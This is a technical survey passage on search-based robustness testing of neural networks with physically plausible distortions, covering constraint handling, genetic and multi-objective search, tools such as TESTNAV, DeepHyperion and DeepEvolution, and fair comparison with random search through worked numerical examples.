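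Suppose that the image of a passing cyclist moves by 1 pixel per millisecond and that each pixel collects 10 photons per millisecond. An exposure of T milliseconds then gives

blur = T pixels, and signal-to-noise ratio = √(10T),

if photon noise is the only noise. At 10 ms the blur is 10 pixels and the ratio is 10. At 1 ms the blur is 1 pixel and the ratio about 3.2. (Goyal and colleagues use the square of this ratio, so they would give 100 and 10.) A tester who sets separate ranges of 1 to 10 pixels for blur and 3.2 to 10 for the ratio has taken all four limits from real pictures. But the ranges also allow 10 pixels of blur with a ratio of 3.2, which this camera cannot produce in this light. Since that picture is both the most blurred and the noisiest, it is probably where the search will end up.

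Read noise strengthens this link. If every photon releases one electron and the read noise is 3 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratios fall to 9.6 and 2.3, so the short exposure loses proportionally more. As *DiffPhysCam* (2025) describes, a photographer can also brighten a picture by opening the aperture, which leaves less of the scene in focus, or by raising the sensor's amplification, which makes the noise stronger.

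### Ways to enforce a linked limit

**Rejection** throws away every candidate that breaks a limit. It needs only a yes-or-no check and keeps every forbidden image out of the results. If the limit concerns only the parameters, the program can check it before making the image. However, rejection can waste most of the candidates. In the camera example, suppose the tester accepts any pair whose ratio is within 5% of the correct value. Only about one in ten random pairs from the two ranges would pass, and with three independent links like this, only about one candidate in a thousand would. Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues (2022), in *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms*, add that rejection ignores useful information about the forbidden candidates, such as whether one only just missed the limit.

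Haj Yahmed and colleagues use a milder form, in which a failure doesn't count if the image falls below 20 decibels. They do this because ranges alone don't keep an image meaningful when several distortions are combined. Their program calculates the fitness before this check, so the search can still move towards images whose failures won't count.

**Repair** changes a forbidden candidate into an allowed one, so no trial is wasted. For a simple range, the program can move the value to the nearest limit or replace it with a random value inside the range. Padhye, Mittal and Deb (2015), in *Feasibility Preserving Constraint-Handling Strategies for Real Parameter Evolutionary Optimization*, found on standard mathematical test functions that moving values to the limit makes the candidates too alike, while random replacement discards information gained from earlier trials. Similar candidates may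 matter less in distortion testing, because the worst fog is often the densest fog allowed. But a tester who also wants to know whether moderate fog causes failures will get few examples of it.

Padhye and colleagues also distinguish between repairing one variable and repairing the whole candidate. Suppose a parent with a visibility of 80 m and a 2 mm drop produces an offspring with 30 m and 4 mm, and the lowest visibility allowed is 50 m. Repairing visibility alone gives 50 m and 4 mm. Repairing the whole candidate moves it back along the line towards the parent until visibility reaches 50 m, which gives a drop of 3.2 mm and preserves the proportion between the two changes. They expect this second method to work better when variables are linked.

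When two values are linked, as blur and noise are, the tester must also decide which one to keep. If the program repairs the forbidden pair of 10 pixels of blur and a noise value of 3.2 by keeping the blur, the picture is heavily blurred and fairly clean. If it keeps the noise, the picture is sharp and noisy. Either rule pushes the search towards one kind of picture. *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) warns that designing a repair can be as hard as solving the original problem, though expert knowledge can make it fairly easy.

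**Penalties** leave forbidden candidates in the population but lower their fitness:

penalised fitness = error score − R × violation.

The search can then pass through forbidden settings on its way to better allowed ones. How well this works depends on the weight R. Let the error score be 1 minus the network's confidence in the right label, and let the violation be the relative error in the signal-to-noise ratio, which is 0.68 for the forbidden pair. If that pair scores 0.9 and the best allowed pair scores 0.6, a weight of 0.2 lowers the forbidden pair's score to 0.76, which is still higher than the allowed pair's. A weight of 1 lowers it to 0.22, so the allowed pair wins. A very large weight works almost like rejection. Testers usually find R by trial and error, according to Padhye and colleagues, and a weight that works for one seed image may fail for another. Scores without an upper limit,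 such as the usual training loss, are riskier because a large enough error can outweigh any fixed penalty.

Some methods raise the penalty as the search proceeds, while others adjust it according to the share of candidates that satisfy the constraints. Rahimi and colleagues report that rising penalties are hard to schedule and sometimes leave the search far from the best solution, and that adjustable penalties introduce extra settings.

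**Feasibility rules** need no penalty weight. An allowed candidate always beats a forbidden one. Between two forbidden candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins, and between two allowed ones, the one with the higher fitness wins. This suits networks that are slow to run, because the program never needs to run the network on a forbidden candidate. When the method fails, it is usually because the search settles too early. Once it has found a few allowed candidates, their offspring fill the population, and the search may never reach a separate group of allowed settings where the network fails more severely.

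A common remedy is to tolerate small violations at first. Rahimi and colleagues describe a tolerance that shrinks with the generation k:

ε(k) = ε(0) × (1 − k/K)ᵖ,

where K is the generation from which no violation is tolerated and p is usually between 2 and 10. With a starting tolerance of 0.5 and p = 2, violations of up to 0.125 still pass halfway through. *Stochastic ranking*, another remedy, leaves it partly to chance whether fitness or violation decides a comparison.

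**Encodings that produce only allowed images** remove the need for any of this. In the camera example, the search varies a single variable, the exposure time T, and the program calculates both blur and noise from it, so every candidate is physically possible and the pair of 10 pixels and 3.2 never arises. Haj Yahmed and colleagues do something similar for missing data. Their sensors record an image line by line or column by column, so they restrict some distortions to whole lines or columns instead of letting the search delete arbitrary pixels.

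The same approach can include the camera's software, which usually sets the exposure to suit the light. Suppose its target is 100 photons per pixel and its maximum exposure is 33 ms. At 10 photons per millisecond, it sets an exposure of 10 ms. At 1 photon per millisecond, it reaches the 33 ms limit, and the picture has 33 pixels of blur and a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.7. The forbidden pair would need a 10 ms exposure in this weaker light, which the software would not set. A search over the amount of light would therefore find pictures that are darker and more blurred, but only in combinations that this camera produces.

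This is usually the best choice when the cause of the link is known. Its weakness is that the results don't reveal errors in the model. If the model rules out 50 ms but the real camera allows it, the search will never try that value, and a range of real pictures will be missing. Many links also have no known formula. General methods can map variables with fixed, independent ranges onto any set of allowed candidates, but Rahimi and colleagues note that these need a lot of computation. Driving simulators are a practical alternative, since they calculate the picture from a description of the scene.

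Testers can combine these methods. They can replace the blur and noise parameters with exposure time, set a range for visibility, and use a rule to reject the few unrealistic combinations that remain, such as fresh raindrops on the windscreen in dry weather.

### DeepXplore's rules

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) was an early tool to put such limits into a search. It took three networks trained for the same task and changed a picture step by step until the networks disagreed. At each step it followed the gradient, which gives the direction in which every pixel should change. The team tried to build the limits into the optimisation with Lagrange multipliers, a standard mathematical technique, but found that most of the limits didn't fit, so they wrote rules that alter the gradient instead. The starting picture meets the limits and no step can break them, so every later picture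 meets them too.

For images there were three rules:

- **Lighting:** all pixels become brighter or darker by the same amount, depending on the sign of the average gradient.
- **Blocked lens:** only the pixels inside one small rectangle may change, and the program chooses where it goes.
- **Dirt:** pixels may change only in several tiny squares, and may only get darker.

The paper's best-known failure came from the lighting rule. A steering network correctly turned left on the original picture, but turned right, towards a guardrail, on a slightly darker one.

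These rules are rough compared with the physical models now in use. Stronger light multiplies the brightness of each point, but the lighting rule adds a constant, which brightens dark areas as much as bright ones and looks more like haze. The blocked-lens rule is the least physical. It changes each pixel inside the rectangle according to that pixel's own gradient, so the result is a small patch of adversarial noise rather than a picture of something covering the lens. Still, the rules gave the search far fewer choices than changing pixels freely would, and they showed that a tester could add such limits without retraining or redesigning the network. Later tools replaced the rectangles with models of what blocks the lens, such as the soft-edged dirt that Hefny and colleagues use.

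### When limits trap the search

*Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation* (Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh, 2022) compares search algorithms under linked physical limits, using aircraft sensor data instead of images. It tests two small networks trained on flight-test measurements from the manufacturer Bombardier. One estimates the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, from data such as speed and weight. The other estimates the temperature of a heated wing edge. The paper derives its metamorphic relations from physics. For example, if the aircraft flies faster and weighs less, the predicted angle should fall, and a rise beyond a small tolerance counts as a failure.

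The limits came from the flight envelope, which gives the speeds an aircraft can reach at each altitude. A speed and an altitude could each be normal but impossible in combination. Other rules tied air temperature to altitude and lowered the top speed when the flaps were out.

The team compared random sampling, a genetic algorithm and *particle swarm optimisation*, which moves a group of candidates through the search space, pulling each towards the best point it has visited and the best point any of them has visited. The table shows the averages when each method generated about 903,000 inputs from the training data. Valid inputs are those that met all the limits.

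| Network | Search method | Valid inputs | Different failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Particle swarm | 44.4% | 25,134 |
| Angle of attack | Random sampling | 31.4% | 3,186 |
| Angle of attack | Genetic algorithm | 27.6% | 2,161 |
| Wing temperature | Particle swarm | 99.1% | 3,885 |
| Wing temperature | Random sampling | 90.2% | 67 |
| Wing temperature | Genetic algorithm | 82.5% | 56 |

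The particle swarm performed best by a wide margin. The genetic algorithm did worse than random sampling, beating it in only one of eight comparisons, where it found 12 failures against 9. Ben Braiek and colleagues suggest that complex limits can make a search stagnate in regions where it keeps producing invalid inputs. The ranking of the methods by number of valid inputs fits this explanation.

However, invalid inputs can't fully explain the genetic algorithm's results. On the angle-of-attack network, roughly 6.3% of the particle swarm's valid inputs exposed a failure, compared with 1.1% for random sampling and 0.9% for the genetic algorithm. On the wing network, more than four fifths of the genetic algorithm's inputs were valid, and it still found fewer failures.

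Crossover may be part of the problem, because it builds a new candidate from pieces of two others and can violate a constraint that both parents satisfy. For example, crossing the allowed camera settings (10 pixels, ratio 10) and (1 pixel, ratio 3.2) can give the forbidden pair (10 pixels, ratio 3.2). An encoding based on exposure time would avoid this, so the result is evidence against combining a search method with a poor encoding more than against genetic algorithms themselves.

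The particle swarm, however, produced many duplicates, which made up 32% of the failures it produced for the angle-of-attack network and 82% for the wing network. Retraining the angle-of-attack network on the swarm's failures also doubled the network's average error on ordinary flight data from 0.5° to 1.0°, while retraining it on the genetic algorithm's much smaller set reduced the error to 0.44°. The Bombardier engineers nevertheless thought that a network with an error of 1° that obeys the physics could be more useful for some purposes than one with an error of 0.5° that often does not.

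## How the search finds distortions that cause failures

The genetic algorithm that did badly on the aircraft networks works the same way on images. The tester supplies a seed image x with its correct label y, an encoding of the distortions, and the physical limits. The algorithm keeps a population of distortion settings θ, scores each one by distorting x and running the network on the result, and combines the better settings into new ones.

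### One run of a genetic algorithm

In the pseudocode below, T(x, θ) is the seed image x distorted with settings θ, and m(θ) is the score, where lower is better. N is the population size, and K is the number of new settings per generation.

```
P ← N random settings within the physical limits
for each θ in P:
    m(θ) ← score of the network's output for T(x, θ)

repeat
    C ← empty list
    while C holds fewer than K settings:
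        a ← better of two random members of P      (selection)
        b ← better of two random members of P
        c, d ← swap some values between a and b    (crossover)
        change some values of c and d slightly     (mutation)
        repair c and d if they break a limit
        add c and d to C
    for each θ in C:
        m(θ) ← score of the network's output for T(x, θ)
    P ← the N best settings in P and C together
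until the query budget runs out or P stops improving

return every setting that made the network fail
```

A small random population can leave gaps in the ranges. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) start one of their searches with Latin hypercube sampling to avoid these gaps. This method cuts each range into as many slices as there are candidates and takes one value from every slice.

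If part of a distortion is random, such as where raindrops land, the program should store the random numbers, or the tester may be unable to reproduce a failure. The program also needs to update labels that depend on position, so *VisualJevBench* (2026), which searches over image manipulations, moves the correct box whenever a manipulation shifts the target.

The score has to measure how close the network is to an error. An image classifier usually outputs a probability for each class, and the *margin* is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class:

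m(θ) = p(y) − max p(k), over all classes k ≠ y.

If the network gives "stop sign" 0.55, "speed limit" 0.33 and "give way" 0.12 for a picture of a stop sign, the margin is 0.22, the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. The network is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021) uses the margin as the fitness to minimise when testing a classifier of handwritten digits. The probability of the correct class alone would be less informative, because a network that gives it 0.45 is right if two other classes have 0.30 and 0.25, but wrong if a single other class has 0.55.

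Other tasks need their own scores. For a steering network, Zohdinasab and colleagues use half the lane's width minus the car's distance from the lane's centre, which becomes negative when the middle of the car leaves the lane. If the tester can see only the winning label, the score has only two values, right and wrong, so it can't guide the search until the first failure is found.

Selection compares two random members instead of always taking the best one, which gives weaker settings a chance to pass on a useful value. Sorokin and colleagues apply crossover with a probability of 0.6 and mutate each value with a probability of one third. Many versions add safeguards against settling on a solution too early. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026), which uses a genetic algorithm to find simulated wrinkles that mislead image classifiers, keeps an elite of the best settings, draws new random ones, and monitors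 whether the search has stagnated for a given number of generations.

### One generation, worked through

Suppose a seed image shows a stop sign, and the search varies the fog density β from 0 to 0.03 per metre and the length L of the motion blur from 0 to 10 pixels. For this invented example, let the network's margin be

m = 0.6 − 12β − 0.04L.

The population has four members:

| Setting | β (visibility) | L | Margin |
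|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 (600 m) | 8 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.025 (120 m) | 2 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.010 (300 m) | 3 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.003 (1,000 m) | 1 | 0.52 |

The network passes all four tests. In the selection step, A is paired with D by chance and wins, and B wins against C. Crossover then swaps the blur lengths of A and B, which gives the children (0.025, 8) and (0.005, 2). The first child has the thick fog of one parent and the long blur of the other. Its margin is 0.6 − 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02, so the network misreads the sign, although neither parent caused a failure.

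The child (0.005, 2) inherited the mild value of both distortions and would have a margin of 0.46 without mutation. Mutation lengthens its blur from 2 to 5 pixels, which lowers the margin to 0.34. The search keeps the best four of the six settings, with margins of −0.02, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.34, and drops C and D. The average margin has fallen from 0.33 to 0.19, using six network queries.

Fog and motion blur have separate causes, so the child that makes the network fail is physically possible. But in the earlier exposure example, crossover combined blur and noise values that no exposure could produce together.

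Crossover works well here because each distortion lowers the margin by an amount that doesn't depend on the other. But real distortions may reinforce each other or cancel out. For example, darkening and overexposure can each make a network fail, but a picture with both may look almost normal. Crossing the two failing settings would then produce a child that passes.

### Searching for failure and closeness together

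In the worked example, more fog and more blur always lower the margin, so a long enough search ends at the largest allowed values, β = 0.03 and L = 10. The resulting picture is physically possible because it stays within the limits, but a tester may learn more from the mildest distortion that causes a failure. Causing errors conflicts with keeping the picture close to its seed, because a stronger distortion usually makes an error more likely but also changes the picture more.

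One solution is to set a minimum closeness, as Mzoughi and colleagues do with their 20-decibel threshold. Another is to combine both goals into a single score, as *When Surfaces Lie* does, but the formula then fixes the trade-off between closeness and error. A multi-objective search avoids choosing a single trade-off by returning a range of compromises.

It compares candidates by *Pareto dominance*. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Here are five invented candidates, where higher is better in both columns:

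| Candidate | Drop in accuracy | Similarity to the seed |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| R | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| S | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| T | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Q dominates R because it does more harm and looks more like the seed. None of P, Q, S and T dominates another, and together they form the *Pareto front*.

The usual algorithm is NSGA-II, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, introduced for optimisation problems in general. Each generation has four steps:

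1. Create N children by selection, crossover and mutation, and merge them with their N parents.
2. Give rank 1 to every candidate that no other dominates. Set these aside, give rank 2 to those that nothing left dominates, and continue until all have a rank.
3. Fill the next population with rank 1, then rank 2, and so on, until a rank no longer fits completely.
4. From that rank, take the candidates with the largest *crowding distance*, which measures how far apart a candidate's neighbours are.

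The program calculates a point's crowding distance by taking the gap between its two neighbours on each goal, dividing it by the full range of that goal, and adding up the results. For Q, whose neighbours are P and S, this gives 0.35/0.60 + 0.25/0.60 = 1.00. For S it gives 0.30/0.60 + 0.40/0.60 = 1.17. P and T are at the ends of the front and get an infinite distance, so they always come first. If only three places are left, Q drops out because S covers a similar compromise and lies in a less crowded part of the front. The program selects parents in the same order, preferring lower rank and, when ranks are equal, larger crowding distance.

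### TESTNAV

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, apply NSGA-II to combinations of distortions. Their tool, from August 2026, doesn't look for the worst setting for a single picture. It applies each combination to a whole test set and measures two things:

δ = max(accuracy on clean inputs − accuracy on distorted inputs, 0),

and ρ, the similarity between the distorted and the clean inputs. Every task has four distortions at six levels, from 0 (none) to 5, which makes 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations.

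The image task uses CaiT-S36, a classifier that correctly labels 86.7% of 10,000 clean pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The distortions are speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation, with severity levels from ImageNet-C. The team measured similarity with SSIM, which compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of each picture with its original, and KID, which uses features from another network to compare the whole distorted collection with the clean one.

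The other three tasks involve text. In QQP, a language model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and in HumanEval and MBPP, a model writes short programs. The distortions include typos, synonyms and extra spaces. The similarity measures are chrF, which compares short strings of characters, and BERT-F1, which compares meaning.

With only 1,296 combinations, the team could test them all, work out the true Pareto front and record how quickly each method found it. The three baselines were random search, which goes through the combinations in random order; greedy search, which keeps moving to the best neighbouring combination and restarts when it gets stuck; and a single-score genetic algorithm, which maximises the smaller of δ and ρ. The table shows the share of the front found so far, averaged over the whole search and ten runs. Random search should score about 0.5 because it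 finds members of the front at a steady rate.

| Task and similarity measure | Size of front | TESTNAV | Greedy | Genetic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, SSIM | 27 | **0.704** | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Images, KID | 27 | **0.686** | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| QQP, chrF | 13 | 0.646 | 0.638 | **0.693** | 0.526 |
| QQP, BERT-F1 | 12 | 0.651 | **0.782** | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 20 | 0.729 | 0.742 | **0.753** | 0.502 |
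| HumanEval, BERT-F1 | 17 | 0.730 | **0.783** | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| MBPP, chrF | 24 | **0.697** | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
| MBPP, BERT-F1 | 30 | 0.690 | **0.751** | 0.631 | 0.490 |

TESTNAV was clearly the best method on images, but it came first in only one of the six text comparisons. Arif and colleagues explain that its advantage is greatest when the front is broad. This explanation fits most of the results in the table, but not the result for the largest front, where greedy search won by 0.06.

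TESTNAV found the complete front up to 2.15 times faster than the baselines that also found all of it. It still had to test between 35.8% and 89.3% of the combinations, so in the worst case it skipped only about a tenth of them. The team chose TESTNAV's settings, such as a population of 110, by trying 64 versions on these same tasks and keeping the one that most often found the known front. The single-score genetic algorithm had to use the same settings. A tester with a new network has no known front to tune on and may see a smaller advantage.

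When the team removed one goal at a time, the search for error alone scored between 0.185 and 0.384, well below random order. It quickly moved to heavily degraded inputs, most of which are dominated by some milder combination. The search for similarity alone scored between 0.612 and 0.771, close to TESTNAV and in at least one case above it. Much of the front therefore seems to lie among mild distortions, which a search can find without using the network's errors. On the image task, several signals from inside the network, including neuron coverage, guided the search no better than TESTNAV did.

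The choice of similarity measure also changes which failures the search reports. Both image fronts have 27 members, but 21 on the SSIM front use only one or two distortions, while 16 on the KID front use three or four. Neither measure accounts for whether a camera could produce the image. For instance, TESTNAV adds noise before blur, whereas in a camera the blur comes first.

### Predicting combinations instead of searching

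TestifAI, the group's other tool, predicts a network's accuracy under three and four distortions from tests with one and two. The prediction depends on how the distortions interact, and Arif and colleagues propose a statistical test for this. If a network's accuracy is 90% under one distortion and 80% under another, it should be 72% under both if the two act independently. If the network instead gets 66% on 1,000 pictures, the gap is 6 percentage points. Chance alone should make the result vary by about √(0.72 × 0.28/1,000) = 0.014, or 1.4 points. The gap is more than four times that, so the distortions are very probably not independent. To test several combinations at once, the method divides each gap by its typical chance variation, squares the results and adds them up, which gives a chi-squared statistic.

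Multiplying accuracies doesn't work when distortions interact, so the tool trains a random forest of 100 decision trees to predict from the severity levels whether the network will be right. With three distortions at six levels, the tool tests the network on 91 combinations and predicts the results for the other 125. Over 90% of its accuracy estimates for the full grid were within 0.1 of the true value. Training on combinations of one and two distortions gave smaller errors than training on the same number of randomly chosen combinations.

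The estimates are less reliable for severe combinations. When all three distortions were at level 3 or higher, every result was a prediction, and the average accuracy was off by up to 0.109. That error may be acceptable for mapping typical performance, but it is a bigger problem when searching for failures, because much of the search covers these severe combinations.

With four distortions, TestifAI needs to run 171 of the 1,296 combinations (13%), far fewer than TESTNAV needed to find a complete front, but TESTNAV measures every result it reports. A tester could combine the two by using TestifAI to predict the whole grid, then starting TESTNAV's search from the combinations with the worst predictions.

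### Finding different failures

Once a genetic algorithm has found the failing setting (0.025, 8), its later generations may fill up with near-copies such as (0.0251, 8.1). A tester learns little more from a thousand of these than from one. *DreamTest* (2026) reports a similar problem in the DonkeyCar driving simulator, where searches that started from known failures used much of their budget repeating those failures.

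An *archive* is a list of the distinct failures found so far. The search can reward each candidate for its *novelty score*, which is its distance from the nearest entry in the archive. The program should first divide each parameter by its range, since a change of 0.01 in β matters more than a change of 0.01 pixels in L. In the worked example, a setting of (0.015, 8) would then be 0.01/0.03 = 0.33 away from the known failure, while the near-copy would be about 0.01 away.

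Sorokin and colleagues added such a score to NSGA-II as an extra goal. A candidate entered the archive only if it was far enough from everything already there, and in each generation random newcomers replaced the lowest-ranked candidates. They tested the result on a digit classifier and on an automated parking system in a simulator. To see how much of the failure region each method covered, they first ran a fine grid of settings and recorded every failure. They then calculated

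CID = average distance from each failure on the grid to the nearest failure the search found,

so lower is better. In one of their illustrations, which has two separate failure regions, a search that covers only one region gets 0.237, and a search that covers both gets 0.084.

On the digits, random search covered the failures better than plain NSGA-II under both loose and strict definitions of failure. On the parking system, it did better under the loosest definition and matched NSGA-II under the other two. Adding a novelty score and new candidates to NSGA-II narrowed the gap by 52.1% on average, but neither this version nor a swarm algorithm beat random search.

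The paper's explanation is that, with two goals, the settings that count as failures fill an area in the plot of one goal against the other, while the Pareto front is only a line along its edge. A search that converges on the line leaves most of the area unexplored. This is a good argument against using NSGA-II to map all failures, but not against using it to find the mildest ones, which are on the line. The parking system also had only three parameters, and random points cover three dimensions much more easily than ten.

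*Feature maps* enforce variety more directly. The tester chooses two or more properties of the test images and divides their ranges into cells. For distorted photographs, the cells could be bands of visibility and blur length. DeepHyperion fills such a map with an algorithm called MAP-Elites:

1. Place some starting inputs in the cells that match their properties.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and mutate the input in it.
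3. Run the network on the new input and find its cell.
4. Store the new input if the cell is empty or if its margin is lower than that of the current occupant.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget runs out. Each cell keeps only one input, so the map holds only one of a thousand near-copies. An input with thin fog is also never compared with one in thick fog, so the finished map shows how close the network comes to failing under each condition.

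For the digits, Zohdinasab and colleagues used the boldness, rotation and discontinuity of the strokes. They dropped a fourth property, smoothness, because the people rating it often disagreed and no formula matched their ratings. In one hour, DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells for each pair of properties. Total failures ranged from about 1,160 to 7,290, compared with 43 for DeepJanus, an earlier search tool, and 111 for DLFuzz, which changes pixels. For a simulated car, DeepHyperion found failures in 53 cells on average with the best pair of properties, compared with 5 for DeepJanus.

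These differences are large, but the totals are not a fair comparison, because DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar inputs where one succeeds and the other fails. The tools also had equal time instead of an equal number of queries, so some of DeepHyperion's lead may come from trying more inputs per hour. The comparison did not include random search.

*Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) describes three developments of the method since 2021. One version prefers parents whose offspring have reached new parts of the map. DeepAtash searches for failures with properties the tester specifies, and DeepTheia extracts the properties automatically. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies the idea to networks that control robots from camera images and instructions. Its search assigns test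 scenes to cells according to the network's internal representation of them, and rewards a new scene if its failure rate exceeds its cell's threshold. The threshold rises gradually as the search finds more scenes with high failure rates in that cell, so further scenes of the same kind receive a smaller reward.

### Why random search is the baseline

Almost any search will find some failures in a fragile network. To show that its guidance helps, a tester has to compare it with random search, which draws settings from the same ranges and learns nothing from the results. If a share p of the allowed settings causes a failure, the chance that n random queries find at least one is

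1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the worked example, failures occur where the fog is thick and the blur is long, a corner that covers about 8.9% of the range's area. Six random queries would have had a 43% chance of finding a failure, and 25 queries would have had a 90% chance. The genetic algorithm's success after six queries is therefore weak evidence that crossover and selection helped. If only one setting in 10,000 failed, 1,000 random queries would have less than a 10% chance of finding a failure, and guiding the search could make a real difference.

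Failures were rare in *Where World Models Break* (2026), which searches a library of 12,016 candidate inputs to test networks that predict how a scene will develop. With 64 queries, random search reached the chosen failure threshold in 10.9% of runs, compared with 40.6% for a standard guided method and 54.7% for the paper's own. By the formula above, the random search rate would imply that only about 0.2% of the candidates exceed the threshold. The average best scores were much closer, at 1.512, 1.547 and 1.572, so the size of the guided methods' advantage depends heavily on the threshold.

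Elaborate searches sometimes bring no benefit. According to *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (2023), random testing has done at least as well as more sophisticated methods on container classes, which are ordinary software components that store data. The genetic algorithm also did poorly on the aircraft networks. *DreamTest* found that no single search algorithm was best in all three of its simulated environments, so an algorithm that works well on one network may not be the best choice for the next.

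Comparing a genetic algorithm with random search is fair only if both obey the same physical limits and draw from the same distribution. Suppose visibility can range from 100 to 1,000 m. If random search samples visibility evenly, visibility will be below 200 m in 11% of its fog images. If it samples β evenly, the share will be 56%. A genetic algorithm that samples β could therefore beat a random search that samples visibility just because it starts with thicker fog. Both methods also involve chance, so each needs several runs. Sorokin and colleagues ran every method ten times, and for the digit classifier they did so with 20 seed images.

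### What a run costs

The number of queries is usually a better measure of effort than time, because it doesn't depend on the computer or the quality of the code. Sorokin and colleagues used a population of 20 over 50 generations for the digits, which takes 1,000 queries per seed image. If distorting an image and running the network on it takes 10 milliseconds, the search takes 10 seconds for one seed image and about 28 hours for 10,000. TESTNAV needs 10,000 network runs for each combination on its image task, so testing the full grid takes almost 13 million runs.

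Distorting an image can take longer than classifying it. In the TestifAI experiments, distorting handwritten digits took 77 times as long as classifying them with a small network. For small colour photographs and a larger network, distortion took 9% as long as classification. A slow physical model, such as the crack simulator that takes 1.6 seconds per picture, would take up nearly all of a search's running time.

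Driving simulators are even slower. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) gives average times of 19 seconds for one simulation of an automated parking system and 1.2 minutes for one of an emergency braking system. At those rates, 1,000 queries take about 5 and 20 hours, and ten repetitions of the braking search would take more than eight days. The random baseline doubles the time, but the tester needs it to tell whether 1,000 random drives would have found the same failures.

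## Three studies, from general image edits to domain-specific distortions

Houssem Ben Braiek and Foutse Khomh, who also worked on the aircraft study, helped build two search tools for images. DeepEvolution (2019) alters images with edits found in any photo program. DiverGet (Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2022) simulates faults in the scanners that record the ground from the air. In September 2026, Yousaf and colleagues tested networks for underwater robots. All three studies search over a short list of distortion parameters, but they differ in how many of those parameters come from the way the images are formed.

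### DeepEvolution

The tool has five edits that change the pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur, sharpness and small random changes) and four that change the geometry (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation). A candidate sets the strength of all nine, and the tool makes five pictures from it. One has only the pixel edits, and the other four each add a single geometric edit. Ben Braiek and Khomh avoided combining geometric edits because they expected this to produce more pictures that don't occur in real situations.

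They tuned the range of each edit by hand and rejected any picture whose structural similarity (SSIM) to its seed fell below a hand-tuned threshold. They then looked through a random sample of the results and judged the pictures correct. The method uses almost no physics. The random changes don't depend on the amount of light, and they aren't linked to the blur by an exposure time.

The fitness measures activity inside the network. A network's units, or neurons, each output a number, and a neuron counts as active if its output exceeds a threshold. The formula is

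fitness = α × (active neurons that the seed did not activate) + β × (active neurons that no earlier picture activated),

with α = 0.1 and β = 1. A picture that activates 40 neurons more than its seed did, three of them for the first time in the whole test, scores 0.1 × 40 + 3 = 7. A picture that activates 60 more than its seed, all of them seen before, scores only 6. There is no term for the network's error. The tool records a failure whenever a picture it has made for its new activity also gets the wrong label.

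Ben Braiek and Khomh ran this search with particle swarm optimisation, as in the aircraft study, and with six other *swarm algorithms*, which also move their candidates instead of breeding new ones by crossover. In particle swarm optimisation, every candidate θ has a velocity v, and each generation updates both:

v ← w·v + c₁r₁(p − θ) + c₂r₂(g − θ), then θ ← θ + v.

Here p is the best point this candidate has visited, g is the best point any candidate has visited, w, c₁ and c₂ are fixed weights, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a candidate has a brightness change of 10 and a velocity of 2, with p = 14 and g = 20. If w = 0.5, c₁ = c₂ = 1, r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.3, the new velocity is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and the brightness change becomes 10 + 6 = 16.

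The other six algorithms differ in how they generate new candidates. Cuckoo search makes many short jumps and a few very long ones, and replaces some of the worst candidates with new ones. The grey wolf method pulls every candidate towards the three best. The whale and moth-flame methods move candidates in spirals around good ones. The bat method mixes moves towards the best candidate with random steps near good ones. The multi-verse method copies values from fitter candidates and tries variations of the best one.

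The networks tested were LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, and CifarNet, which classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Both were simple networks even in 2019. Each algorithm ran for ten generations with a population of ten. The table shows the results for 100 seed images from each collection. The last column counts the digits that LeNet and a compressed copy, which stored each weight in 16 bits instead of 32, classified differently.

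| Method | Coverage, MNIST | Coverage, CIFAR-10 | Errors, MNIST | Errors, CIFAR-10 | Disagreements, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed images only | 50.9% | 53.2% | – | – | – |
| Bat | 96.4% | 98.0% | 963 | 642 | 70 |
| Cuckoo | 96.1% | 98.3% | 3,499 | 3,001 | 136 |
| Grey wolf | 94.6% | 97.8% | 2,411 | 1,929 | 103 |
| Moth-flame | 95.1% | 97.5% | 2,955 | 2,387 | 78 |
| Multi-verse | 90.1% | 96.5% | 774 | 764 | 66 |
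| Particle swarm | 94.0% | 97.5% | 2,913 | 2,403 | 86 |
| Whale | 95.9% | 97.7% | 3,601 | 2,335 | 69 |
| TensorFuzz | – | – | – | – | 17 |

Coverage is the share of neurons that at least one picture activated. With 50 seed images, it rose from 44.8% to between 86.6% and 94.9% on MNIST, and from 48.0% to between 93.8% and 96.8% on CIFAR-10. Doubling the number of seed images roughly doubled the number of errors, so the search kept finding errors after coverage had almost stopped rising.

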